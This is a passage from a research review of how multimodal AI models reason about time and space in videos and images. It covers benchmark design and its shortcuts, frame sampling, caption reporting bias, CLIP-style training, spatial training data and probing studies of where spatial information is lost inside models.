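4. Predicting what comes next. A basketball has just left a player's hand. Will it go in?

MMR-Life's temporal questions cover all of these except duration, which few tests include. *TemporalVQA* (January 2025) tests duration by showing models two pictures and having them estimate how much time passed between them. In a video with timestamps, a model can find the duration by subtraction, but with two pictures it has to know, for example, how fast buildings go up. In the other part of the test, models have to put events from consecutive video frames in order. The paper's title includes the question of whether multimodal models can understand time and ends with "The answer is No!" That answer no longer holds for the order of simple events.

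### What falls between the frames

Many video tests give a model a fixed number of evenly spaced still frames, often 16. In a 60-second clip, 16 frames that include the first and last are four seconds apart.

If a model sees one frame every four seconds, a one-second event has only a one-in-four chance of appearing in any frame, and an event must last eight seconds to be certain of appearing in two. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 55 metres between frames. Even when an event appears in a frame, its direction may not be visible, since a hand on a door handle could be opening the door or closing it. Two frames can also leave the direction unclear. Someone who makes three-quarters of a turn clockwise between them looks exactly the same in both as someone who makes a quarter turn counterclockwise, and no amount of reasoning can recover the difference.

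More frames shrink the gaps but cost more tokens. At two frames per second, the same clip gives 120 frames, half a second apart.

A model also has to know when each frame occurred. Gemini and Qwen3-VL use timestamps, and *Watch and Listen* (2025) also describes special time tokens, position codes for time and a separate time encoder. Time tokens involve rounding, so if a model had 100 of them for a ten-minute video, each would cover six seconds. The developers of the Momentor model added a time encoder to correct these rounding errors.

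Information about time doesn't help a model if its language part doesn't use it. *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the visual features inside two video models. The probes recovered the information about time with over 90% accuracy in most cases. The language parts of the models did much worse, even when they received the same information as text.

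### Questions that don't need the video

A model can answer some video questions from a single frame. If the question is what a man is doing and one frame shows him holding a pan over a stove, the model hardly needs the rest of the video. It can answer other questions from their wording alone.

*Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) found that models did almost as well without the full video on some kinds of question in MVBench, a widely used video test with 20 kinds. On four kinds that were supposed to need the whole video, GPT-4o scored 62.8% from one random frame and 65.8% from the video. Guessing would give 23.8%. On another four, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.3% with no pictures and 63.7% with the video. Some wrong options were absurd, such as removing something *into* something. In the counting questions, the answer was "3" in 90 of 200 cases. A question about a television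 series listed the names of its characters, so a model could answer from memory.

*TOMATO* concludes that earlier tests probably overestimate how well models reason about time, because a few frames, or frames in the wrong order, are often enough to answer the questions. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that models do very well on existing tests even when the frames are scrambled.

One remedy is to filter the questions. For *TIME* (2025), researchers showed several models one random frame per question and discarded the question if two or more of them got it right. Cores and colleagues instead designed a new test, TVBench, whose questions are hard to answer without the order of events. It has about 2,500 questions of ten kinds and follows three rules:

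- The wrong options must fit the same video. If a scene moves from a prison to a bus, the options are "from prison to the bus" and "from the bus to prison". In another task they are putting on a jacket and taking it off.
- The wording must not help. Six of the ten tasks use the same options for every question, and in most of these each option is right equally often.
- Knowledge of the world must not help, so there are no questions about the plots of television shows.

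### Shuffled and reversed videos

To check the design, Cores and colleagues withheld the video, gave models only one frame, or changed the order of the frames. Guessing scores 27.3% on MVBench and 33.3% on TVBench.

| | Text only | One frame | Shuffled | Reversed | Normal video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench, Tarsier-34B | 35.7 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| MVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.2 | 48.5 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
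| TVBench, Tarsier-34B | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 27.2 | 55.5 |
| TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.6 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 | 47.6 |

Tarsier-34B, an open video model, did as well on MVBench when the videos ran backwards as when they ran forwards. On TVBench, its accuracy fell almost to chance when the frames were shuffled and below chance when the videos were reversed.

The below-chance scores on reversed videos are a good sign. A reversed video of someone taking off a jacket shows someone putting one on, but the answer key still lists "take off" as correct. On these questions about opposite actions, Tarsier-34B scored 84.4% with normal videos and 19.1% with reversed ones, so it chose the action that the reversed videos showed about 81% of the time.

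The 2024 models could handle only some of the tasks. When they had to pick the right order of several actions from four options, none scored above 31.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Models have since improved a lot. The best score in 2024 was 55.5%. In results that Cores and colleagues added in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.35%, Gemini 4 Argon 86.82% and GPT-6.1 Sol 86.71%. People scored 94.8% on a sample of 400 videos, with a margin of error of at most 4.5 points, so a small gap probably remains. The three new models received two frames per second, and some of the improvement may come from denser sampling.

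### Which way the video runs

*RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a test built entirely on video reversal, and its latest version includes models released up to September 2026. Each question comes with two videos, one the reverse of the other. The wording and the four options are the same for both, but the right answers differ. A model must get both right to score, so one that ignores frame order and always gives the same answer scores zero. Random guessing would score about 6% (¼ × ¼).

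The videos last 20 seconds on average, and the models receive 32 frames from each, about two-thirds of a second apart. The last column covers a harder subset, chosen because the first and last frames don't reveal the answer.

| | Normal video | Reversed video | Both right | Both right, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.5 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 64.0 |
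| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.5 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 44.4 |

Leading models can nearly always tell which way a simple event runs, such as whether someone is tying or untying a shoelace. They use the order of the frames, and when the frames were shuffled, the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, fell from 66.8% to 7.4%.

All 20 models did worse on reversed videos than on normal ones. On the hard subset, the commercial models struggled almost only with reversed videos, getting 60.7% to 67.8% right, compared with 93.5% to 95.3% on normal videos. The models probably rely on how events usually go. Without any frames, Qwen3.8-27B still answered 51.5% of the questions about normal videos correctly, but only 30.4% of those about reversed videos.

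The main scores may overstate how well the strongest models do. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions used to make the questions and could reject videos, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed the questions. Events that these models couldn't describe were probably left out of the questions. The commercial models also received all the questions about a video at once, so one question could give hints about another. There is no human score to compare the models against.

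In *SpatialLogic-Bench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also reversed the order, using only two pictures. Both come from a video of a robot doing a job, such as putting an orange into a cart, and the model has to say which shows the job closer to completion. The test has 28,250 pairs, and each pair appears in both orders. People scored between 97.3% and 100%, depending on how far apart the pictures were in the video.

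GPT-4o scored 99.8% when the later picture came second and 53.7% when it came first. It therefore chose the second picture almost every time when that was right and 46.3% of the time when it was wrong. The difference between these two rates, about 54 points, measures how well it could tell the pictures apart. A model that always chose the second picture would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.7% and 77.7%, which gives about 60 points on the same measure. It was slightly better than GPT-4o at the task, although GPT-4o scored far higher when the pictures were in chronological order.

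The time between the pictures also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.3% on the pairs closest in time and 100% on those furthest apart, where the change was easy to see.

### Predicting what comes next

Models do much worse when they have to judge motion or predict an outcome. *ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 two-option questions about short videos. In prediction questions, each clip ends just before the outcome so that it doesn't show the answer, but at a point where a person could still judge the outcome confidently.

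The table combines their 15 tasks into four groups. The scores are percentages. GPT-5.4, the best model, had its thinking mode on. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer in each task.

| Kind of question | People | GPT-5.4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, such as which car is faster | 96 | 70 | 58 |
| Spatial relations, such as whether a car fits between two cones | 96 | 74 | 63 |
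| Outcomes, such as whether a shot goes in | 84 | 52 | 54 |
| Physical dynamics, such as whether a Jenga tower stays up | 94 | 61 | 60 |
| All questions | 91 | 62 | 58 |

Only three models scored higher than the 58% they would get by always giving the most common answer. On the prediction questions, GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. People also found these questions the hardest, since even a good judge of basketball sometimes mispredicts a shot.

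Some of this failure may come from frame sampling. GPT-5.4 got 16 frames per clip, and a basketball is in the air for only about a second. Each clip is cut off late enough that someone who watches all of it has enough evidence, but a model that sees only every fourth or tenth frame may not.

In a small experiment on whether more evidence would help, researchers showed people and Gemini 3.1 Pro the first half, the first three-quarters, or all of each of 20 basketball clips and asked whether the ball went in. People scored 80%, 90% and 100%. Gemini scored 50%, 65% and 60%, so it was often wrong even when the video showed the result. Random guessing would match or beat that last score, 12 out of 20, about one time in four. But if the researchers kept Gemini's default of one frame per second, the ball could have passed through the hoop between frames.

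Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored about the same with 16 shuffled frames (51.9%) as with 16 ordered ones (52.0%). Both scores are close to what guessing would give, so shuffling could hardly have lowered the score. If the model had understood the videos, similar scores would have meant that it ignored their order.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 8,000 questions about real-world videos, including how objects move, what someone is trying to do, and what would happen next. Eleven trained people scored between 84.81% and 95.14%, with an average of 90.62%. This human baseline is more reliable than most because each person answered every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 27 models, scored 57.26%.

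The models again received 16 frames per video. To check whether they could recognise the relevant content, the team paired 200 questions with simpler ones about something visible in the same frames, such as whether an object was present. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the original questions. Recognition errors therefore explain only part of the failure. Missing frames could also contribute, because a model can recognise a ball in one frame while the bounce that decides the answer falls between two others.

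### Is this a separate problem from space?

Many questions about time are also questions about space. To predict whether a basketball shot will go in, you have to work out where the ball is in each frame and how far it is from the hoop. In Gu and colleagues' analysis of 300 wrong answers, 28.8% came from failing to follow what happened where and when. That category combines space and time, so the counts can't separate errors about time from errors about space. Another 23.7% came from taking the wrong viewpoint or frame of reference. In one case, models were asked which way a surfer was facing relative to the shore, and they answered relative to the wave.

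The reversal tests can separate mistakes about time from errors in reading positions. GPT-4o's scores on the robot pictures differed by 46 points when only the order of the pictures changed and every position in them stayed the same. Newer models are also weak on reversed videos, where again only the order changes. Errors in reading positions would not produce these results, but relying on the usual order would, and that is a mistake about time.

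Being good at ordering events doesn't make a model good at spatial reasoning, either. Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.82% on TVBench but 55.4% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. I think the distinction from analogy, between what a model can name and what it has to measure, fits the scores best. States like "tied" and "untied" are easy to name, and once each frame has such a label, ordering the frames is simple. Whether a ball will drop into the hoop depends on its speed and path, which the model has to estimate from the pictures. If so, predicting a shot and judging how far a chair has turned are hard for much the same reason.

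Gu and colleagues' results are compatible with this but don't prove it. Models that did well on one of their six categories nearly always did well on the others, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.96. But the 27 models ranged from very small to very large, and differences in general strength alone would produce that pattern. In a more direct test, the team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,409 questions, either about intentions or about physical dynamics. Practice in one skill carried over only partly to the other. Training on intentions raised the model's score by 7.3 points on intentions and 1.4 on dynamics, while training on dynamics raised it by 4.3 points on intentions and 6.0 on dynamics.

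Better spatial information can also fix some failures on videos. One ViSTR-Bench task asks where an object is relative to a moving camera. Li, Liu and colleagues reconstructed each scene in 3D and gave GPT-5.4, with its thinking mode off, ten extra views of the scene. Its score rose from 63.4% to 80.2%, while people scored 99.6%. Another task asks which way a person moves relative to an object. For this one, they instead gave the model a written summary of the motion in the video. Its score rose from 78.6% to 83.9%, the same score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

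## Does the gap come from what the training data say?

In the MMR-Life paper, Li and colleagues write that the gap arises because models can easily acquire analogy and deduction by associating features or memorising explicit reasoning paths, but struggle to learn more abstract representations of the world, such as those of space and time. For example, a model could link ballet dancers and jockeys with Degas by associating features, and it could have memorised the usual steps for ranking poker hands from text.

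The paper doesn't test this explanation, which predicts that models relying on associations should fail at analogies between unfamiliar things, and that models relying on memorised paths should fail at new kinds of puzzle. Results from 2026 contradict both predictions, at least for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 matched meaningless shapes by their pattern, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The explanation fits the results on space better. It predicts that models should cope only when typical layouts help. The best model does draw floor plans about as well as people, while GPT-6 Astra Pro can rarely tell that a chair has turned.

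One explanation for the gap is that the text that comes with pictures rarely mentions position or time. "Abstract" is probably the wrong word for what models lack, since an ARC rule is more abstract than the position of a lamp.

### What captions leave out

People who write captions leave out what is obvious or beside the point, which Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. For example, someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field. A model that learns from these captions gets little practice with the information they omit.

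The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to say enough, but no more than the situation needs, and to avoid misleading anyone. "A cat left of a dog" is accurate, but it gives one animal undue importance and leaves open whose left is meant, so most people would write "a cat and a dog". They do mention position when a small, movable thing is near a large one, so "a poster above a bed" is natural and "a bed under a poster" is not. People also leave out obvious information about time. Nobody captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will then fall.

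To measure the omission, the team searched four sets of training text for words that signal each type of reasoning. A search for "right of" also finds "right of way", so they checked 100 matches of each type in each set by hand and corrected the totals. These are the estimated percentages of texts that contain each type of reasoning.

| Source of the text | Spatial | Temporal | Counting | Negation |
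|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| COCO, captions by paid writers | 3.7 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Training set of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Training set of Molmo | 2.2 | 0.3 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the LAION captions, about thirty times as often as all the spatial relations together.

Other counts differ in detail because the exact shares depend on the word list. *Stitch and Tell* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2025) found clear spatial information in 1.7% of the samples in Conceptual Captions, 5.1% in COCO and 7.3% in Flickr30K. The share was below 8% in every general-purpose dataset the paper checked. The search probably missed many spatial phrases, because it found clear spatial information in only 19% of VSR, a dataset made specifically for spatial relations.

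*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) reports that 0.2% of the captions in LAION contain spatial prepositions, but that is still about 4 million captions. Many of these are poor training examples, though. "Left" sometimes means the viewer's left and sometimes the left of the person in the picture. One caption with "behind" quotes an internet joke about a late bus, and the picture shows no bus.

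Captions contain even less information about time. COCO's organisers told caption writers not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, and only about one COCO caption in a thousand contains temporal reasoning. Video models also seem to rely on patterns in wording. Two models in *From Vision to Language* (2026) strongly favoured captions with "before" over captions with "after" when they received no video.

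People can write about space and time when asked. In 2026, Kamath and colleagues hired people to caption the same 100 COCO pictures under different instructions. Under COCO's own instructions, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned time and 8 mentioned spatial relations. With instructions to include both, the counts rose to 44 and 14. Asking for one type of information didn't lead people to include the others, so a developer who wants captions about time has to request them.

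### Why matching pictures to captions rewards naming things

Captions also shape the vision encoder. Many encoders learn by a method known from OpenAI's CLIP, in which the network sees a large batch of pictures and captions and has to work out which belong together. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a scaling factor, the penalty for picture *i* is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

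The sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss approaches zero when the picture's own caption scores far above every other one.

Suppose the batch holds 32,000 pairs, and one picture shows a Bernese mountain dog under a table. Other captions will probably mention dogs, so the encoder gains by learning to recognise the breed. It gains from learning "under" only if another caption is nearly identical but has a different preposition, such as "a Bernese mountain dog on a table", and the batch will almost never contain one. The encoder can therefore score very well while ignoring how things are arranged. Kamath and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis in 2023, with some evidence.

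They photographed household objects on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table, and tested whether encoders' vectors represent position consistently. If they do, subtracting the vector for "mug under table" from the one for "mug on table" and adding the one for "bowl under table" should give a result closest to the vector for "bowl on table". This worked 9% of the time on average for four CLIP-type encoders. When they instead coloured the objects red, yellow, green or blue, it worked 61% of the time. The encoders also picked the right colour caption out of four every time, but the right position caption only 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

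The colour test is a good control because the pictures and the method hardly changed. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the matching objective and how much from the captions, because captions mention colours far more often than positions.

In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the encoder's training objective by building versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, that differed only in their encoders. Some encoders, such as CLIP, had learned by matching images with texts, while another, AIMv2, had learned by generating content. They conclude that encoders trained mainly to match do not reliably support spatial reasoning, but their scores only partly support this. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 73.9% on a counting test, but only from 55.8% to 56.2% on a test of statements about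 spatial relations. On CV-Bench's questions about flat pictures, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.6%, although the paper's text lists that test among AIMv2's successes. The objective probably matters for some visual skills, but changing it did not make LLaVA good at spatial reasoning.

### Adding the missing words

If captions are the problem, adding captions that describe where things are should help. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model in three ways and tested it on their own photographs (*What'sUp*) and on the positions of objects in two existing picture collections. The scores are percentages.

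| Training | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| 300,000 examples with spatial captions from COCO and GQA | 26.7 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
| 4 million web captions that contain prepositions | 33.1 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| The same web captions plus copies with the opposite preposition | 29.3 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The web captions made almost no difference. The purpose-made captions helped with similar pictures but not with What'sUp, which includes unusual arrangements such as a dog on a table. The caption copies with the opposite preposition were meant to force CLIP to attend to position. With them, CLIP could narrow the choice to the right pair of captions, but it didn't consistently learn which of the two was correct.

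CLIP only scores how well a caption fits an image, so this experiment is weak evidence about models that write answers. Yin and colleagues tested one that does, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They joined pairs of pictures side by side and combined their captions, as in "the left part shows" one thing and "the right part displays" another. When these pairs made up about a fifth of the model's image-text data, its score on the Spatial-MM test rose from 42.0% to 43.8%. Randomly rotating the pictures without changing the captions raised the score to 43.0%. Rotation adds no spatial words, so part of the gain from the joined pictures may not come from spatial words either. Adding about 10,000 questions and answers about left, right, above and below during fine-tuning raised the score more, to 46.2% or 48.6% depending on how the pictures were paired.

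The evidence that rare captions cause weak skills is also partly correlational. Kamath and colleagues' 2026 tests cover whether one object is on, under, left of or right of another, whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event, and which attribute an object does not have.

| Model | Spatial | Before or after | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CLIP model tested | 28.4 | 52.0 | 12.7 |
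| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 74.5 | 28.4 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 80.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3 | 84.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 64.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

People get essentially all of these right. Across 32 versions of CLIP trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs, larger models and more pairs steadily improved object recognition but not the spatial or temporal scores. Captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

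Models that write answers did much better, but the share of spatial captions doesn't explain which did best. Molmo's training text has about half LLaVA's share of spatial captions, yet Molmo scored 26 points higher. Its developers had trained it to point at objects using coordinates, which the caption count leaves out. By 2024, several models had nearly solved these simple relations, so a shortage of words such as "under" can't fully explain why 2026 models fail to notice a turned chair. Captions presumably mention a chair's angle even more rarely than left and right, but the counts above don't cover angles or distances.

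### Millions of spatial questions

Developers no longer need people to write down where things are, because a program can calculate the distance between a sofa and a lamp from a 3D scan of a room and use it to write a question. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, trained several open models on about 8 million spatial examples, many of them about changes of viewpoint. These are the results for InternVL3-8B, in percent.

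| Test | Guessing | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube, scenes seen from a few viewpoints | 33.0 | 41.5 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| VSI-Bench, videos of rooms | 34.0 | 42.1 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| MMSI-Bench, questions across several pictures | 25.0 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 97.2 |
| 3DSRBench, 3D relations in photographs | 45.8 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 95.7 |
| EmbSpatial, relations from a robot's position | 25.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 90.3 |

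This is the best evidence that data are a large part of the problem. The small trained model beat GPT-5 on the first three tests with no change to its architecture or size. But the gains were uneven, and the largest was on MindCube, whose own training questions were part of the training data. On MMSI, where experts wrote the questions by hand instead of filling in templates, the model still trails people by 54 points. Fine-tuning on SpaceCast-Bench's question types likewise helped little elsewhere, and the specialised spatial models did no better than guessing on SpaceCast-Bench.

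It isn't clear how much more models can gain from additional data. Cai and colleagues saw the gains level off as they added examples, and they suggest that further progress may need a different approach. But *SSR* (2026), which describes another small spatial model, reports that scores on VSI-Bench rose steadily as the training data grew from 20% to 100% of the full set.

*Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, an October 2026 review by Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, compares 28 works on training data of this kind, with datasets ranging from about 5,400 examples to 2 billion.

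Most training sets show scenes from a single view, although models struggle most when they have to change viewpoint or frame of reference. Depth measurements help if the model has trained with them. One model trained on depth images got over 99% of depth questions right, compared with 84% to 90% for models that used only ordinary pictures. GPT-4o had no such training, and giving it a depth image lowered its score on object positions from 70.6% to 61.8%.

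A large training set isn't always necessary. On 14 tasks, one team used only about 7,000 examples and got better results than ordinary fine-tuning by rewarding spatial details that a program could check. The order of training can also matter slightly. A model scored 43.9 on VSI-Bench when it learned to locate objects before it learned spatial relations, and 40.7 when it learned both at once.

One team found that training a model only on viewpoint questions barely helped with less related tasks and lowered some scores, while training on the team's full range of tasks helped on every outside test. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) also reports gains on five outside tests and in robot control. Many such claims are hard to judge because only 10 of the 28 works used a main test made independently of their own training data, and only 6 measured human performance. Spatial training can also weaken a model's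 other abilities, and 8 of the 28 didn't properly check for this.

Training on more pictures can also teach a model to rely on the wrong cue. In ordinary photographs, more distant things usually appear higher in the frame. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that most examples in existing spatial tests follow this pattern, so a model can appear to judge depth when it is only judging height in the picture.

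Mallahnezhad and colleagues point out that a gain from better data doesn't rule out the architecture or the training objective as causes of the gap. Fine-tuning might supply knowledge that a model lacked, or it might teach the model to use information it already had. The experiments in *Sophon* (2026) favour the second explanation, since fine-tuning there mostly changed how the language part of the model used image features and changed the encoder little.

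### Seeing without acting

People also learn about space by moving around. Neuroscientists distinguish two pathways in the visual parts of the brain. The ventral stream mainly identifies things, and the dorsal stream handles position and guides movements such as reaching for a cup. Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2025) argue in *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning* that models combine something like the ventral stream and the brain's language network but have no working equivalent of the dorsal stream. *WOVEN* (2026) makes a similar argument and lists shifts of viewpoint and the motion of objects among the hardest tasks for models.

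Leonard and colleagues tested GPT-4o with pictures of a figure and a cube. It always identified correctly whether the cube was in front of the figure or behind it, which children can work out by about the age of two. It failed to say whether the cube was on the figure's left or right when the figure's view differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees or more. People answer such questions more slowly as the angle grows, a sign that they rotate the scene in their minds. With a prompt to swap left and right when the figure faced the camera, GPT-4o improved on those pictures but not at the angles in between, where that rule doesn't settle the answer.

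The brain comparison was less clear. The team compared activity inside LLaVA-1.5 with the brain activity of one person who had watched videos of 180 kinds of action. LLaVA's grouping of the actions was slightly more like the ventral stream's than the dorsal stream's. But LLaVA's activity predicted the person's about equally well in both streams, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

A follow-up study weakens the argument that models need to act, because a model learned to take another viewpoint from labelled pictures, without moving anything. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B got every question right when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera and every question wrong when it did not. After they fine-tuned it with special tokens for the position of the figure's shoulders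 and hips and the direction it faced, it answered all the questions it had missed. Giving the same information in ordinary words brought it to 85%, and on real photographs the words did slightly better than the tokens. Leonard and Murray conclude that models need a suitable format for orientation, which more of the usual data would not provide.

Developers of robot models are collecting the kind of experience that Leonard and colleagues have in mind. The training data for *MolmoAct2* (2026) include simulated scenes with questions about the viewer's own motion and the consequences of actions. Its developers say such examples are hard to collect from static web data. If these data help, the benefit may come from the action or just from the extra views. Researchers could test this by comparing a model that chooses its own movements with one that only sees recordings of them.

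### Why analogy and deduction would be strong

A good explanation of the gap should also explain why models do better at analogy and deduction. Captions explain analogy fairly well, because they are full of the names, colours and styles that a model needs to match paintings or trainers. They also fit the results on KiVA, a test of changes to everyday objects, where colour was easy and rotation was hard. Captions explain little of the skill at deduction, because hardly any of them contain an argument. That skill must come mostly from ordinary text, which fits the high exam scores of the text-only DeepSeek-R1.

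Reporting bias may also help models with deduction. People write out the steps of a proof or the rules of a game because a reader couldn't otherwise know them, but they leave out the position of the sofa because anyone can see it. Kamath and colleagues didn't test this extension of their argument, but it would explain both the models' strength in deduction and their weakness in spatial reasoning.

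Negation helps compare the explanations because it doesn't involve space or movement. A missing dorsal stream therefore gives no reason to expect models to struggle with it, but the caption argument does. In the 2024 results, negation was the weakest skill for nearly every model, and GPT-4o did worse than guessing. Still, how often a skill appears in the data is only a rough guide to performance. Molmo's training text contains about ten times as much negation as temporal reasoning, yet Molmo was better at judging before and after, even allowing for guessing.

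*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a finding that, on artificial mazes and maps, text-only models did better with a written description than vision-language models did with the same information in a picture. This counts against the idea that models have no useful representation of space. Commercial models on SpaceCast-Bench also improved a lot when they received the room's layout in words, so they mainly have trouble getting the layout from the picture.

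The missing-action explanation also accounts for the models' strengths, because it assumes they can recognise things and use language. It fits their failures on viewpoint and motion, but not their progress on ordering events, since leading models learned to tell tying a shoelace from untying it without handling one.

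## Do models fail to see spatial relations, or fail to use what they see?

Commercial models did much better on SpaceCast-Bench when they were given the room's layout in words, so with photographs alone they probably failed either to work out the layout or to use it in their answers.

### Where an answer can get lost

If a model wrongly says a lamp would be on your left when you sit on the sofa, the mistake could have started in any of three places.

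| Place | What goes wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | The encoder's vectors don't record where the lamp is | No classifier can work out the lamp's position from the vectors, and training only the language part doesn't help |
| Handover to the language model | The vectors record the position, but the language part doesn't make use of it | A classifier can find the position, and the model answers correctly when it gets the layout in words |
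| Reasoning | The language part has the layout but turns it to the sofa's point of view incorrectly | The model makes the same mistake when it gets the layout in words |

Outside researchers can run classifiers on a network's internal activity only if they can download the model. With commercial models, they have to compare a model's answers to the same problem posed in pictures and in words.

### Dots instead of objects

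*Sophon*, from November 2026, tests models on images with no recognisable objects. Each image shows 30 to 60 blue points on a plain grey background with grid lines, along with a red copy of the points that a program has shifted, rotated or resized. The model has to say whether the two sets line up, which way the red points should move, which of two images shows the better match, or how large the change is. Depending on the image, the points lie on a line, a Cartesian grid (positions given by x and y) or a polar grid (positions given by an angle and the distance from a centre).

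Four open models scored between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Three leading models did far better, with 82.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81.4% for GPT-5.4 and 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight groups of questions and 71% on the eighth, which asks for directions on a polar grid.

The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on a spatial test with ordinary photographs, yet on *Sophon* it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation. A version with four times as many parameters in its language part averaged only 3.6 points more.

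The leading models also fail completely in one case, but this doesn't show in their averages. This table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about which way the red points should move, where guessing would give 50%.

| Choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 87 | 80 | 82 | 49 |
| Up or down | 85 | 93 | 86 | 53 |
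| Inward or outward | 73 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| Clockwise or counterclockwise, Cartesian grid | 52 | 47 | 46 | 49 |
| Clockwise or counterclockwise, polar grid | 49 | 50 | 52 | 49 |

None of the models could tell which way to turn the points. The paper doesn't give people's scores for these questions alone, but rotation was hard for people too. Their estimates of the angle correlated with the true angle at 0.69 on polar grids and only 0.20 on Cartesian ones.

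### What the network holds

To find out whether the open models had the information they needed, the *Sophon* team used probes, like the researchers who looked for information about time inside video models. A linear probe takes the vector *h* from one layer of a network and computes, for example,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers fit the weights *w* and the number *b* on images with known answers, then test the probe on other images. If the probe does well, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

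Probes on five vision encoders identified the direction of the change 83% to 85% of the time. In the language parts of the four open models, probes distinguished left from right 80% to 86% of the time at every layer, including the last, at the position where the model produces its answer. The information was therefore preserved through the whole network, but the models' own answers were no better than guesses.

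The team also replaced the picture with a list of the points' coordinates. On questions about points on a line, LLaVA-NeXT rose from 47% to 89% at judging whether the sets lined up, and from 41% to 85% at naming the direction. The larger Qwen model gained about 40 percentage points at judging whether a rotated set lined up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the questions about a line. The size of its gain is unclear because the paper gives its score with pictures as 76% in one table and 47% in another.

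### Which layers had to change

The team then fine-tuned the open models on 1,000 examples using low-rank adaptation. This method keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices with few numbers to learn. The researchers could apply the correction to one part of the network at a time to see which part mattered.

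| | Before training | Projector only | All but the last five language layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.6 | 49.1 | 82.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | 53.5 | 51.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Across the four models, training all but the last five layers of the language part gave at least 96% of the improvement from training all of it, while training only the last five gave at most 17%. Training only the encoder left accuracy unchanged in three of the four models. When the team trained the encoder and the language part together and then removed the encoder's corrections, accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points.

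The team concludes from this that the open models have the spatial information, but the language part doesn't pass it on in a form that its last layers can turn into an answer.

### Is the information only waiting to be passed on?

There is strong evidence that errors on shifts and changes of size arise after the encoder. Probes on the encoders were 97% to 100% accurate on these changes, and training the language part fixed most of the errors. It is less certain that the language part already contained the answer but failed to output it.

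A probe can find information that a model has no means of using, because the probe learns from labelled examples how to extract it. The model's choice of word depends on something else. It prefers "left" to "right" when

(u_left − u_right) · h > 0

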